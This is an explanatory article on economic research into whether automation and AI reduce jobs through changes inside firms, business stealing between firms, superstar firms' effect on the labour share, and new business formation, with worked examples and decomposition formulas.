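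The share would be stronger evidence about technology's role if it had risen more in industries where technology could replace more work. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared industries by their exposure to automation patents from the 1980s. They measured employment changes at old and new firms as a percentage of each industry's total employment in 1978.

| Change associated with one standard deviation more exposure | By 1982 | By 1998 |
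|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 points (standard error 1.84) | −9.39 points (6.57) |
| Firms entering in 1977 or later | +0.82 points (1.28) | +5.94 points (7.17) |

The early loss at existing firms is fairly clear, since the estimate is 2.7 times its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. The later gain at new firms is much less certain, because its standard error is larger than the estimate and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 20. The figures are therefore consistent with new firms eventually replacing most of the lost jobs or none of them.

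The measure of exposure also uses patents filed during the period, so an industry's troubles may have encouraged inventors to look for ways to save labour there. And the figure for early job losses at existing firms doesn't separate jobs they automated from jobs they lost to competitors.

### Where routine jobs disappeared

Occupational records go back much further than data on firms. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compared the texts of patents with descriptions of the work in each US occupation since the mid-nineteenth century. Employment grew more slowly, or fell, in occupations whose tasks were on average closer to new inventions. Both existing workers and newcomers were affected, and the effect was generally larger for older workers, much as it was among the telephone operators. But the records do not show which firms adopted the inventions,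 so they cannot be used to tell whether existing employers automated the work or were replaced by new ones.

This requires data that link workers to firms. Researchers can then split the decline in the share of routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, into changes within surviving firms, shifts between them, and the entry and exit of firms. The earlier formula splits a change in jobs in much the same way.

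Suppose two insurers employ 500 people each, and 60 percent of the staff at both are clerks. If each reduces clerks to 50 percent of its staff, the clerks' share of industry employment falls by 10 points, all of it within firms. If instead one insurer closes and a new one opens with 500 staff, 40 percent of them clerks, the industry's share also falls to 50 percent, but the whole decline comes from firms' entry and exit.

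Between 2000 and 2014, middle-level routine jobs in Finland's private sector lost ground to both more and less skilled work. *Within and Between Firm Trends in Job Polarization* (Kerr, Maczulskij and Maliranta, 2020) finds that changes inside continuing firms and the entry and exit of firms both contributed. *The March of the Techies* (Harrigan, Reshef and Toubal, 2016) finds that the job mix in France's private sector shifted within firms between 1994 and 2007, but shifted more because the mix of firms changed.

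These results are evidence against the assumption that routine work declines only as existing employers automate it. But they do not show that technology caused the decline, because a French manufacturer that moves assembly abroad and closes its domestic factory also reduces the share of routine jobs in France.

### Growth from firms that stay

The strongest historical evidence against a dominant role for firm turnover comes from *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019). Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow estimated how much productivity growth across the US economy between 1983 and 2013 came from firms replacing competitors' products (creative destruction), improving their own or inventing new kinds of product. They concluded that most of the growth came from incumbents, and that incumbents' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction.

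The researchers inferred the sources of growth from employment at individual businesses, without observing innovations or products. In their model, a firm makes one or more products and needs workers for each. Suppose a firm has ten products with ten workers each. If it improves one product, it might sell a little more and hire two people. If a rival takes over that product, the firm no longer needs the ten workers who made it, and a firm that loses its only product closes. If most growth came from this kind of takeover, known as creative destruction, there should be many very large gains and losses of jobs. In the US data, extreme changes were less common than such a model predicts, and small changes made up more of the total. Young firms also had only a modest share of employment.

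This inference depends on how quickly a company's employment changes after it gains or loses a product. If a company that loses a product keeps its workers for a while or moves them to other work, a large competitive loss appears as several small reductions in staff. The method could then misclassify some creative destruction as gradual improvement.

The result is easier to reconcile with Esposito and Zhang's 42 percent because the two studies define entrants differently. Garcia-Macia and colleagues treat a firm as an entrant for its first five years, while Esposito and Zhang count a firm founded in 1980 among the later entrants in 1998. If that firm spends its second decade improving its own product, Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute the improvement to an incumbent, but Esposito and Zhang include the firm's jobs in the entrants' share.

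Growth inside existing firms also does not necessarily mean task automation. The study is about sources of productivity growth, and a firm can raise productivity by improving its product as well as by making it with fewer workers. A company that improves its product may take customers from competitors and hire more people to serve them.

### What decided the route

In steel and telephones, how new technology changed employment depended on whether existing workplaces could adopt it and whether newcomers could reach their customers. An integrated steel plant could not become a minimill, and builders could easily buy reinforcing bars from a new supplier, so the change came through the rise and fall of firms. Telephone companies could replace the switchboards in their exchanges, and subscribers could not easily change networks, so the change came through the automation of tasks within existing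 firms. Retailing was closer to steel, since shoppers could go to another shop.

Established companies did well in all three industries, even where many old workplaces closed. AT&T kept its network, chains opened the new shops, and some steel companies ran both kinds of plant. Turnover was therefore higher among workplaces than among firms. Workers at a closing plant benefited little if its owner had opened another one in a different state.

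Both routes could also take decades. AT&T took 59 years to go from its first dial telephones to its last, and minimills took 25 years to grow from about a quarter of the market for hot-rolled bar to four-fifths. A study that ended in 1977 would have found that most American bar steel still came from the old plants.

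## Do firms that automate grow at their rivals' expense?

In most industries some firms automate before others, and both kinds can stay in business for years. A factory that installs robots may lower its prices and win customers from a rival, which then lays off workers even though it hasn't automated anything. Economists call this business stealing, although it is legal and customers usually benefit. It is part of the between-firm shift in the earlier formula for splitting a change in jobs. The best evidence on it so far comes from robots, because customs records, tax files and surveys show which firms bought them and when.

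### Robots in France and Spain

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers that operated throughout 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots in that period, but these were mostly large and employed a fifth of the country's manufacturing workers. Hours worked grew 10.9 percent more at the adopters than at similar firms in the same industry, and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew 20 percent more. Relative to the other firms, adopters therefore used about 9 percent less labour per euro of value added, but more labour overall.

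The researchers then measured how much each firm competed with robot adopters. Suppose a firm earns 60 percent of its sales from car parts, where adopters have 30 percent of the market, and 40 percent from garden tools, where they have 10 percent. Its exposure to competitors' robots is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22 percent. Firms with the same main industry often differ in exposure because they have different sidelines. Among such firms, employment fell by 2.5 percent for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, in an estimate that gives larger firms more weight.

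The estimated employment gain from a firm's own robots shrinks to 3.5 percent when competitors' robots are taken into account and larger firms are given more weight. Adopters had about a fifth of the jobs, so their gains raised industry employment by 0.7 percent. Losses to competitors' robots lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. The estimate of the gains is imprecise, and they may have been zero, but the estimated effect on competitors is 2.3 times its standard error.

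These figures are correlations. A firm that expects more orders may hire people and buy robots at the same time, and the comparison cannot rule that out. The data also cover only firms observed in every year (a balanced panel), so they leave out any jobs lost when a competitor closed.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Among firms that stayed in the survey throughout, those that adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50 percent over the next 18 years, while those that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 percent. Adopters were already larger and more productive before they adopted robots, so much of that gap may reflect which firms chose them. The researchers therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. On this comparison, robots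 raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by about 10 percent.

In Spain, too, firms without robots lost jobs as their rivals adopted robots. Koch and colleagues estimate that these firms lose 10 percent of their jobs when robot users make half of an industry's sales, compared with an industry that has no robots. The firms were also more likely to close, which adds to turnover.

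*Robots and Work* finds a similar pattern at American plants between 2010 and 2022. Employment rose by about 15 percent at plants that adopted robots, compared with plants in the same industry and local labour market that did not. Non-adopters lost jobs, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry.

### Why comparing firms does not give the industry total

Most studies of automation compare firms that adopt a technology with firms that do not. If the non-adopters lose business to the adopters, the comparison counts their loss as part of the adopters' gain. Let a be the percentage change in jobs that automation causes at adopters, and b the change it causes at other firms in the industry. The comparison measures only the gap between them, d = a − b. If adopters start with a share w of the industry's jobs, the change for the industry is

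w × a + (1 − w) × b = b + w × d

Knowing d is therefore not enough. Suppose adopters have a fifth of the jobs and a study finds a gap of 10 percentage points. That finding fits all of these industries:

| Change at adopters | Change at other firms | Gap | Change for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 0% | 10 points | +2% |
| +8% | −2% | 10 points | 0% |
| +5% | −5% | 10 points | −3% |
| 0% | −10% | 10 points | −8% |

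A 2 percent loss at the other firms would cancel the gain, and is easy to miss when spread over many firms. In the earlier four-firm example, a comparison of the two survivors would show the adopter 41 points ahead, even though the industry lost 14 percent of its jobs.

The Spanish estimates show how much this matters. Suppose robot users and other firms each start with half of an industry's jobs. If robot users gain 10 percent and the others lose 10 percent, total employment stays the same. But if the estimated 10 percent gain is only the difference between robot users and other firms, and the other firms lost 10 percent, then robot users barely grew and the industry lost about 5 percent of its jobs.

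As in the four-firm example, business stealing reduces employment only if the firm that wins the orders needs fewer people to fill them than the firm that loses them. Before French adopters bought robots, they paid workers about the same share of value added as other firms did, so the robots seem to be why adopters needed less labour for the same output. If so, task substitution at one firm reduced employment at another.

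### A French study that finds gains

In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about French industry. They studied manufacturers from 1995 to 2017 and looked at industrial machinery in general, including robots, conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools.

To separate the effect of machines from the effect of good business, the researchers looked for improvements in machines that had nothing to do with the French firms buying them. French firms tend to stay with foreign suppliers they know. *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand* (2022), the researchers' survey of the field, gives the example of one firm that imports 80 percent of its machines from Italy and another that imports 20 percent from there. If Italian machines become better value, the first firm has more reason to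 automate than the second. The researchers inferred such improvements from the suppliers' growing sales to other European countries, which a boom at the French firm could not explain.

By this method, a firm that increased its machinery by 10 percent employed about 3.7 percent more people. Its competitors lost jobs, as in the robot studies. But when a whole industry increased its machinery by 10 percent, its employment rose by about 9 percent. Employment rose by only about 5.5 percent among firms present in every period, which suggests that new firms and fewer closures accounted for much of the industry's gain.

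An industry can gain jobs when its firms take business from competitors abroad. Aghion and colleagues found a clear rise in industry employment only where imports had a large share of the market. In those industries, 10 percent more machinery was associated with 4 percent more jobs. Where imports had a smaller share, the estimate was 1.7 percent, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. Individual firms gained about equally in both kinds of industry, which fits the idea that they take business from competitors in both and only the competitors' location differs.

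Foreign competition may help explain why automation reduces employment in some countries but not in others. It cannot easily explain why two studies of French manufacturing disagree, since both cover much the same industries. Their disagreement probably has more to do with the kind of machine. Robots take over human work directly, but they account for a tiny part of spending on equipment. Much other machinery replaces or improves older machines, which can lower prices without displacing many people.

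Earlier work by three of the same researchers supports this explanation. They found that employment fell in French areas whose industries installed more robots, although the result weakened once they accounted for each area's share of manufacturing. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that areas with more investment in the broader range of machinery gained both jobs and pay.

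The studies also measured industry employment differently. Acemoglu and colleagues built their industry total from estimates for surviving firms. Those estimates come from comparing firms within an industry, so they miss anything that affects all the firms equally, such as a general rise in exports. The researchers also found weaker employment in industries with more robots, but this too is a correlation. Aghion and colleagues counted industry employment directly, including new and closed firms, and had a better way to separate causation from correlation. Their finding that machinery in general increased employment is therefore the more convincing causal result, but it does not overturn the estimated losses from robots.

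AI may be more like the robots where it does work that people are paid to do, such as answering customers' calls. Many firms that could use it this way, including insurers and accountants, also compete mainly with others in the same country. If the French pattern holds for them, most of the jobs lost to business stealing will be domestic.

### Firms that adopt AI

It is harder to tell which firms use AI than which ones own a robot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* searched online CVs for staff who put AI systems in place, then matched what those systems did with the tasks of each occupation at the firm. When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI rose by one standard deviation, its share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14 percent. When the unevenness of exposure across tasks rose by one standard deviation, the share rose by 8 percent. Faster growth at firms that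 used AI offset much of the remaining loss.

Those firms also tended to be larger, more productive and better paying. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each firm's use of AI from the companies it usually hires from. If the health insurer United Health often hires from the retailer Target, and Target takes on more AI developers, some of them will later move to United Health whatever its own prospects. The estimated effect of AI on growth was larger with this method, which is evidence that selection does not fully explain the growth. The method could still mislead if firms that hire from each other also share growing markets.

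The estimates also suggest that jobs moved between firms. Food preparation and serving has little exposure to AI, but its share of employment fell because restaurants and similar employers use little AI and grew more slowly than firms that use it. About half of the change in occupations that the study links to AI came from differences between employers, and the other half came from changes within firms. But an occupation's share of employment can fall without anyone losing a job. The data on AI use end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before the current language models.

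*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched more recent data on AI spending at 21,559 US firms with workforce records from online professional profiles. All three authors work for the companies that supplied the data: Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payment software, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

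Roughly the top third of adopters by spending paid an average of $34 a month per employee. Over the two years after adoption, their headcount was about 10 percent higher than that of similar firms that had not adopted yet. Entry-level jobs rose by 12 percent. The other adopters spent about $3 per employee, and their headcount did not change significantly.

Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of the selection bias, since the typical firm that never adopted was growing 1.6 percent a year, while the typical heavy spender was growing 8.9 percent before it adopted. But some bias remains. Heavy spenders already differed from their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, and chance alone would usually produce one such month or none. They had only 27 employees on average, and a third of all adopters had venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money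 may hire ten people and buy AI subscriptions for them in the same month, and payment records cannot show which decision led to the other.

The result is stronger for the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by about 13 percent and had not differed from the comparison group in the months before adoption. No other sector showed a statistically clear gain.

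Even if AI caused all this growth, it would add few jobs. Based on average firm size, the heavy spenders had about 44,000 employees before they adopted AI, out of roughly 2.5 million at all the firms in the study. Growth of 10 percent would add about 4,500 jobs, and a 0.2 percent loss of jobs at the other firms would offset that gain. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results count against predictions of broad job loss, but they did not measure losses at competitors. Their results are better evidence against the narrower claim that firms cut staff as soon as they spend heavily on AI.

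Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent at European firms without reducing employment. They accounted for selection by predicting each firm's use of AI from that of similar American firms. With the same number of workers, a firm whose output per worker rises by 4 percent has 4 percent more to sell. Some of the buyers may be new to the market, but others may have left a competitor.

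### Junior staff at AI adopters

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used American CVs and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment did not fall.

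This is the opposite of what Kharazian and colleagues found for entry-level jobs, perhaps because the two studies cover different kinds of firms. A software start-up with 27 employees can spend heavily on AI without advertising for a specialist to introduce it. Companies that do advertise for one are likely to be larger and have more routine junior work to automate.

Selection could also produce the fall in junior hiring. Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. If those companies also adopted AI early, their junior hiring would have lagged behind other firms' even if AI had replaced nobody.

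If adopters took customers from other firms (business stealing), and those firms then hired fewer juniors, the gap between the two groups understates the fall in junior employment at adopters. But other firms may have hired the juniors whom adopters turned away, in which case the gap overstates the loss for the whole industry.

### The missing evidence on competitors

Unlike the French and Spanish robot studies, none of these AI studies estimates losses at adopters' competitors. Research by Tania Babina and colleagues comes closest. It found, according to Aghion and colleagues' survey, that investment in AI went with faster employment growth in both individual firms and whole industries. The industry-level growth is some evidence that adopters did not grow only at the expense of domestic competitors. But the research predates the current language models, and firms may have invested most in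 industries that were growing anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* cites other work that attributes the link between AI and firms' growth to selection.

The French method could work for AI if researchers linked payment records like Ramp's to data on what each firm sells. They would also need to know which firms do not use AI. Kharazian and colleagues report that in a Census Bureau survey around the end of 2025, 18 percent of American firms said they used AI, compared with about 78 percent in a survey of executives. If many supposed non-adopters already use AI, comparing them with adopters will understate AI's effects on both groups.

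## Will work and income move to a few very large firms?

Business stealing could eventually leave an industry with a few very productive firms, which economists call superstar firms, that make most of the sales with relatively few workers. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used US census data from 1982 to 2012 to argue that the growth of these firms lowered the labour share, the part of the value a firm or industry produces that goes to its workers. Over that period, sales on average became more concentrated in each industry's largest firms, and employment did too, but less. Firms with more than 5,000 employees had 28 percent of US jobs in 1987 and 34 percent in 2016.

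### How the labour share can fall without automation

Suppose an ordinary furniture maker sells a table for $100. Leaving out the wood, it spends $60 on labour and $30 on equipment, and keeps $10 as profit. A superstar makes the same table with $36 of labour and $18 of equipment, sells it for $90 and keeps $36. Labour is two-thirds of costs at both firms, but workers get 60 percent of the value at the ordinary firm and 40 percent at the superstar. The difference comes from the markup, the ratio of price to cost:

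labour share = labour's share of costs ÷ markup

Autor and colleagues expect the most productive firms to have higher markups, because they can charge less than their rivals without passing on all of their cost advantage to customers.

Now suppose each firm starts with $100 million of value added and everyone earns $50,000. The superstar then takes half of the ordinary firm's business.

| | Superstar | Ordinary firm | Industry |
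|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $100m → $150m | $100m → $50m | $200m → $200m |
| Labour share | 40% → 40% | 60% → 60% | 50% → 45% |
| Jobs | 800 → 1,200 | 1,200 → 600 | 2,000 → 1,800 |

The industry loses 200 jobs and its labour share falls by 5 points, even though neither firm has automated anything. The whole job loss would count as a between-firm shift under the earlier formula for splitting a change in jobs.

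Several things could move business to a few very large firms. Online price comparison makes it easier for customers to find the cheapest seller, and some services become more useful as more people join them. Software can also give large firms an advantage. Walmart invested heavily in stock and delivery tracking systems that a smaller chain might not have been able to afford.

In the model that Autor and colleagues use, tougher competition makes every firm lower its markup, which raises each firm's labour share. The industry's labour share falls only if enough business moves to high-markup firms to outweigh this, which depends on how much productivity varies between firms. The researchers doubt that weak enforcement of competition law is the main cause of rising concentration, because European trends were similar and the industries that became more concentrated also tended to become more productive.

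### What the census data show

An industry's labour share is an average of its firms' labour shares, weighted by their value added. Let s be a firm's labour share and w its share of the industry's value added. Then

industry labour share = Σ w × s = s̄ + Σ (w − w̄)(s − s̄)

where a bar marks a plain average that counts every firm equally. The last term is negative when bigger firms have lower labour shares. Firms that open and close add two more terms, so the change over a period is

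Change = change in survivors' s̄
+ change in survivors' Σ (w − w̄)(s − s̄)
+ w of closing firms × (survivors' labour share − closing firms' labour share)
+ w of new firms × (new firms' labour share − survivors' labour share)

The third line uses figures from the start of the period and the fourth uses figures from the end. Both weight each group's labour share by value added. In the furniture example, the plain average stays at 50 percent and the second line accounts for the whole 5-point fall.

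Autor and colleagues applied this method to successive five-year periods and added up the results. The manufacturing figures below show pay and benefits as a share of value added. The others show payroll as a share of sales, because the census does not record value added outside manufacturing.

| Change in percentage points, 1982–2012 | Average survivor | Shift between survivors | Closures | New firms | Total |
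|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.2 | −18.7 | −5.5 | +5.9 | −18.5 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 |

In manufacturing, the average surviving firm's labour share hardly changed. The whole fall in the sector's labour share came from business shifting between surviving firms, towards those with lower labour shares. Closures also lowered the sector's share, because the firms that closed had higher labour shares than the survivors. But new firms had high labour shares too, perhaps because they kept prices low to win customers, and their entry roughly offset the effect of closures.

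The pattern is much weaker in services, where many of the jobs most exposed to AI are. Over 30 years, the shift of sales between surviving service firms lowered the sector's ratio of payroll to sales by less than one percentage point, and the overall ratio rose slightly.

The labour share fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated. In manufacturing, an extra 10-percentage-point rise over five years in the four largest firms' share of sales went with an extra fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. There was no such link when concentration was measured by employment. This fits the superstar argument, in which a firm can dominate an industry's sales without employing many of its workers.

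### Rising stars in manufacturing

The shift between survivors combines two changes. Firms that already had low labour shares may have grown, as in the furniture example, or firms may have lowered their labour shares as they grew. Kehrig and Vincent (2020) separated these changes in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, using data on individual American factories. The manufacturing labour share fell from 61 percent in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012, while the median factory's labour share rose by more than 3 percentage points.

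Kehrig and Vincent tested three explanations for the falling labour share at factories that stayed open from 1967 to 2012. The labour share of this group fell from 55 percent in 1982 to 33 percent in 2012. In the "Big Player" scenario, factories that were already large cut their labour shares. When the researchers kept each factory's weight in the group at its 1982 level and let its labour share change as it really did, the group's labour share fell by only 4 points. In the "Superstar" scenario, factories that already had low labour shares grew faster. When the researchers kept labour shares at their 1982 levels and let the weights change, the group's labour share rose by 5 points. The remaining explanation is the "Rising Star" scenario, in which the same factories gained business and lowered their labour shares at the same time.

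Income moved much more than work did. By 2012, half of manufacturing value added came from factories with labour shares below 32 percent, but the distribution of employment had changed little. Kehrig and Vincent compared the fifth of factories with the lowest labour shares in each industry with the rest. Over the preceding five years, the low-share factories' value added had risen by more than half relative to the others', while their employment and wages had grown no faster.

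A typical factory in the lowest fifth had a nearly 60 percent chance of leaving it within five years. These factories also charged higher prices than their competitors and raised them as they grew. A factory that grew by becoming more efficient would be expected to lower its prices, so Kehrig and Vincent conclude that changes in demand, such as a newly popular product, played a large part.

Factory openings and closures had little effect on the labour share, but they may have had a large effect on jobs. Kehrig and Vincent cite an estimate by Teresa Fort and colleagues that they may account for 88 percent of employment changes in American manufacturing. If a factory with 500 workers and a labour share close to the industry average closes, 500 people lose their jobs, but the industry's labour share barely changes.

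### Large firms may automate first

*Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) argues that automation can produce the same pattern. A car maker that wants robots to do its welding has to pay engineers to rearrange the plant and write the software, however many cars it makes. Suppose this costs $1 million and saves $2 per car. A firm that makes a million cars a year recovers the cost in six months, while one that makes 100,000 takes five years. The larger firm automates, lowers its price and grows. The smaller one keeps its old method, and its labour share may rise as wages go up.

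Automation within one large firm can appear in the data mostly as a shift of business between firms. Suppose an industry has one large firm with half of the value added and 99 small firms with the rest, all with labour shares of 60 percent. The large firm automates, its labour share falls to 40 percent, and its share of the industry's value added rises to 75 percent. The industry's labour share falls by 15 points, to 45 percent. But the unweighted average of the 100 firms' labour shares falls by only 0.2 points, so under the method Autor and colleagues used, the other 14.8 points count as a shift between surviving firms. If the large firm hadn't automated, moving business between the firms wouldn't have changed the industry's labour share, since they all started at 60 percent.

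If we weight each firm by its average size over the period, as in the earlier formula for jobs, 12.5 points come from the change within the large firm and 2.5 from the shift between firms. The census result therefore shows that the typical firm did not cut its labour share, but automation may still have been important.

Large firms automate more. Hubmer and Restrepo cite a survey of 300,000 American firms covering 2016 to 2018, in which the largest 1 percent of firms in each industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms just above the middle in size. They also estimate that a 1 percent increase in capital would have raised output at the largest listed manufacturers by 0.11 percent before 1980 and by 0.31 percent after 2000. This change suggests that machines had taken over more of the work, since higher markups alone would not cause it.

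The researchers then built a model in which cheaper capital and tougher competition could each lower the labour share. In manufacturing, cheaper capital alone produced the whole 20-point fall, while competition alone had almost no effect. In retail, the labour share of value added fell by 12.7 points. Competition and the resulting shift to high-markup firms accounted for about a fifth of that fall but 90 percent of the rise in concentration.

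These results show that automation could have caused the pattern, but are weaker evidence that it did. Hubmer and Restrepo assumed that no other forces were at work and chose the size of the two changes to match the actual falls in the labour share. The factory data are also harder to explain by automation, since a welding robot does not normally stop saving labour after five years. Their model allows for a partial rebound because successful firms raise their markups for a while and then lower them, but it does not explain why prices rose at the growing factories. Demand and automation may both have contributed.

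### AI use by firm size

Hubmer and Restrepo name large language models as a technology that widens the range of tasks firms can automate. Large firms are using AI first, as we would expect if adopting it has high fixed costs. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that the 18 percent of US firms that used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 percent of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it.

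Two-thirds of the firms that used AI said they used it only to assist with tasks, and 2 percent of firms reported that it had reduced employment. But firms that used it in more functions and spent more on it were more likely to report job cuts, and firms that had integrated it more widely tended to perform better. Hubmer and Restrepo's model would predict roughly this pattern, although firms that were already doing well may simply have had more money to spend on AI. Wider use does not necessarily reduce a firm's total headcount, since Babina and colleagues linked investment in earlier AI to faster employment growth.

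### What executives expect

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives of US companies around the end of 2025. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of 0.7 percent in 2026, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply a loss of about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of the workforce, with an error range of roughly 260,000 to 740,000.

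The executives also expected the share of their employees doing routine clerical work, such as data entry, to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, mostly because of cuts at large firms. They expected growth in skilled technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to make up part of the difference, mostly at small firms. Even if the total number of jobs stays the same, a clerk who loses a job at a large bank is unlikely to get one as an engineer at a small software company.

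If these expectations are right, work will move slightly towards smaller firms, but income may not. The typical large firm expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 2.4 percent in 2026, compared with 1.6 percent at the typical small firm. That gap is about as wide as the gap in expected employment growth, so it seems to arise mainly because large firms expect to need fewer workers, while AI raises sales by a similar percentage at both. This looks more like task substitution at large firms than large firms taking business from small ones. However, executives may be bad at predicting such losses, since a small firm might not foresee losing customers to a larger competitor.

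### Would cheap AI remove the advantage of size?

Subscriptions let small firms use AI without building it. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of small firms' AI spending and 54 percent of large firms'. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, but the small firm's spending was higher per employee, at $357 compared with $258. Small firms were also catching up. Fewer than half had invested in AI by 2025, but many more planned to do so in 2026, according to an earlier version of the study.

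Hubmer and Restrepo removed the fixed cost of adoption from their model and kept the same fall in the price of capital. Manufacturing's labour share still fell by 20 points, but it fell at every firm, and the largest firms gained no market share. If AI is cheap to adopt, it could therefore reduce workers' share of income without shifting business towards large firms.

A firm that subscribes to an AI service still has to reorganise its work around it, and much of that reorganisation costs the same for an insurer with 10,000 claims as for one with a million. Large firms also spend a larger share of their AI budgets on hardware and on developing their own systems. Firm size should matter least where workers can use a general chatbot for drafting or research, and most where AI has to run a company's own processes.

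Income could also concentrate in the firms that sell AI. If thousands of accounting firms each replace a $50,000 clerk with a $10,000 subscription, a few suppliers could gain a great deal of revenue without any of those accounting firms becoming large. Baslandze and colleagues note that a small number of technology companies account for much of the investment in data centres and cloud computing. Comparing only large and small accounting firms would not reveal this shift, because the suppliers are in a different industry.

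### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could apply Kehrig and Vincent's three scenarios to AI if they had each firm's sales, payroll and AI use over several years.

| What happens after AI spreads | Scenario | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that already had low labour shares gain business | Superstar | Business moves between firms |
| Firms that were already large lower their labour shares | Big Player | Large firms automate first, or raise their markups |
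| Firms gain business and lower their labour shares together | Rising Star | Automation, or a surge in demand |

Labour's share of a firm's costs can help distinguish automation from higher markups. The superstar furniture maker spent $36 on labour and $18 on equipment, so labour was two-thirds of its costs, as at its rival. Raising its price would not change that share. If AI took over some of the work and the firm spent $24 on labour and $26 on equipment and software, labour would fall to 48 percent of costs. The calculation has to include AI subscriptions, which firms usually record as running expenses. A study that counted only the equipment and software a firm owned could miss much of the automation.

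In the Rising Star case, prices and time would help show why a firm is growing. A firm that grows because AI has cut its costs should be able to charge less than before, while one with a newly popular product can charge more. Savings from automation should also last longer than a product's popularity. With only two or three years of data, researchers could easily mistake a few temporarily successful firms for a permanent change in the industry.

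## Is AI bringing in new firms, and do they hire?

Large firms are adopting AI first, but AI may also make it cheaper to start a competitor. A founder can use a language model for work that once required an employee or contractor. If many more people start firms as a result, AI could change employment through the rise and fall of firms, even where most existing firms adapt. The size of this effect depends on how many of the new firms hire and how many people they need.

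### Half a million applications a month

The most recent evidence comes from applications for employer identification numbers, which Americans usually file when they start a business. Every employer needs a number to pay payroll taxes, and many people who work alone get one too, for instance to open a business bank account. Americans filed 501,609 applications in October, after seasonal adjustment, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 2026. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, notes that almost none of these founders plan to hire.

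The US Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's business applications, or one in 18, will lead to a firm with a payroll within four quarters. The projection comes from a statistical model of how earlier applicants behaved, so it will be too high if founders who use AI hire less often than similar founders used to.

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared business applications in 19 sectors between October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and March 2026. The monthly total rose from about 419,000 to 478,000. Professional services, such as law and consulting, accounted for two-fifths of the increase. Applications in that sector grew by 46 percent, compared with 7 percent in construction. Each additional point on an index of AI exposure, which runs from −2 in farming to 2 in finance, was associated with 15 percentage points more growth in applications. This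 link appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and then strengthened from the spring of 2024.

Gallacher's estimates imply that, for a sector in the middle of the exposure index, total applications rose by about 13 percent while applications from founders who planned to pay wages fell by about 28 percent. The fall was smaller in more exposed sectors, but the trend line still shows a drop of about 5 percent at the exposure level of finance, the highest of the 19 sectors. Exposed sectors are therefore attracting more people who want to start a business, but apparently not more who intend to hire.

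Solo founders also account for a disproportionate share of the growth on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new products, according to Kim and Kang (2026) in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*. They studied more than 160,000 launches and found a sharp rise after ChatGPT's release. Teams still took most of the top places in the site's rankings.

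### New firms in exposed industries

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each industry's exposure to AI by how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks its workers do. They compared how industries above and below the median changed after generative AI spread in late 2022. Business applications grew about 4 percent more in the more exposed group, and the projected number of new employers grew about 6 percent more. In Data Axle, a commercial database of American businesses, the number of new firms grew over 20 percent more.

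The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The Data Axle comparison gives 286 industries equal weight, and the typical industry had only seven new firms a year, so an increase from seven to nine firms counts about as much as one from 700 to 875. The study's averages also imply that the database recorded only about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau projects more than 300,000 new employers. The estimate describes the typical industry in a small sample of new firms, so it does not mean that AI has increased the number of new firms in the United States by 20 percent.

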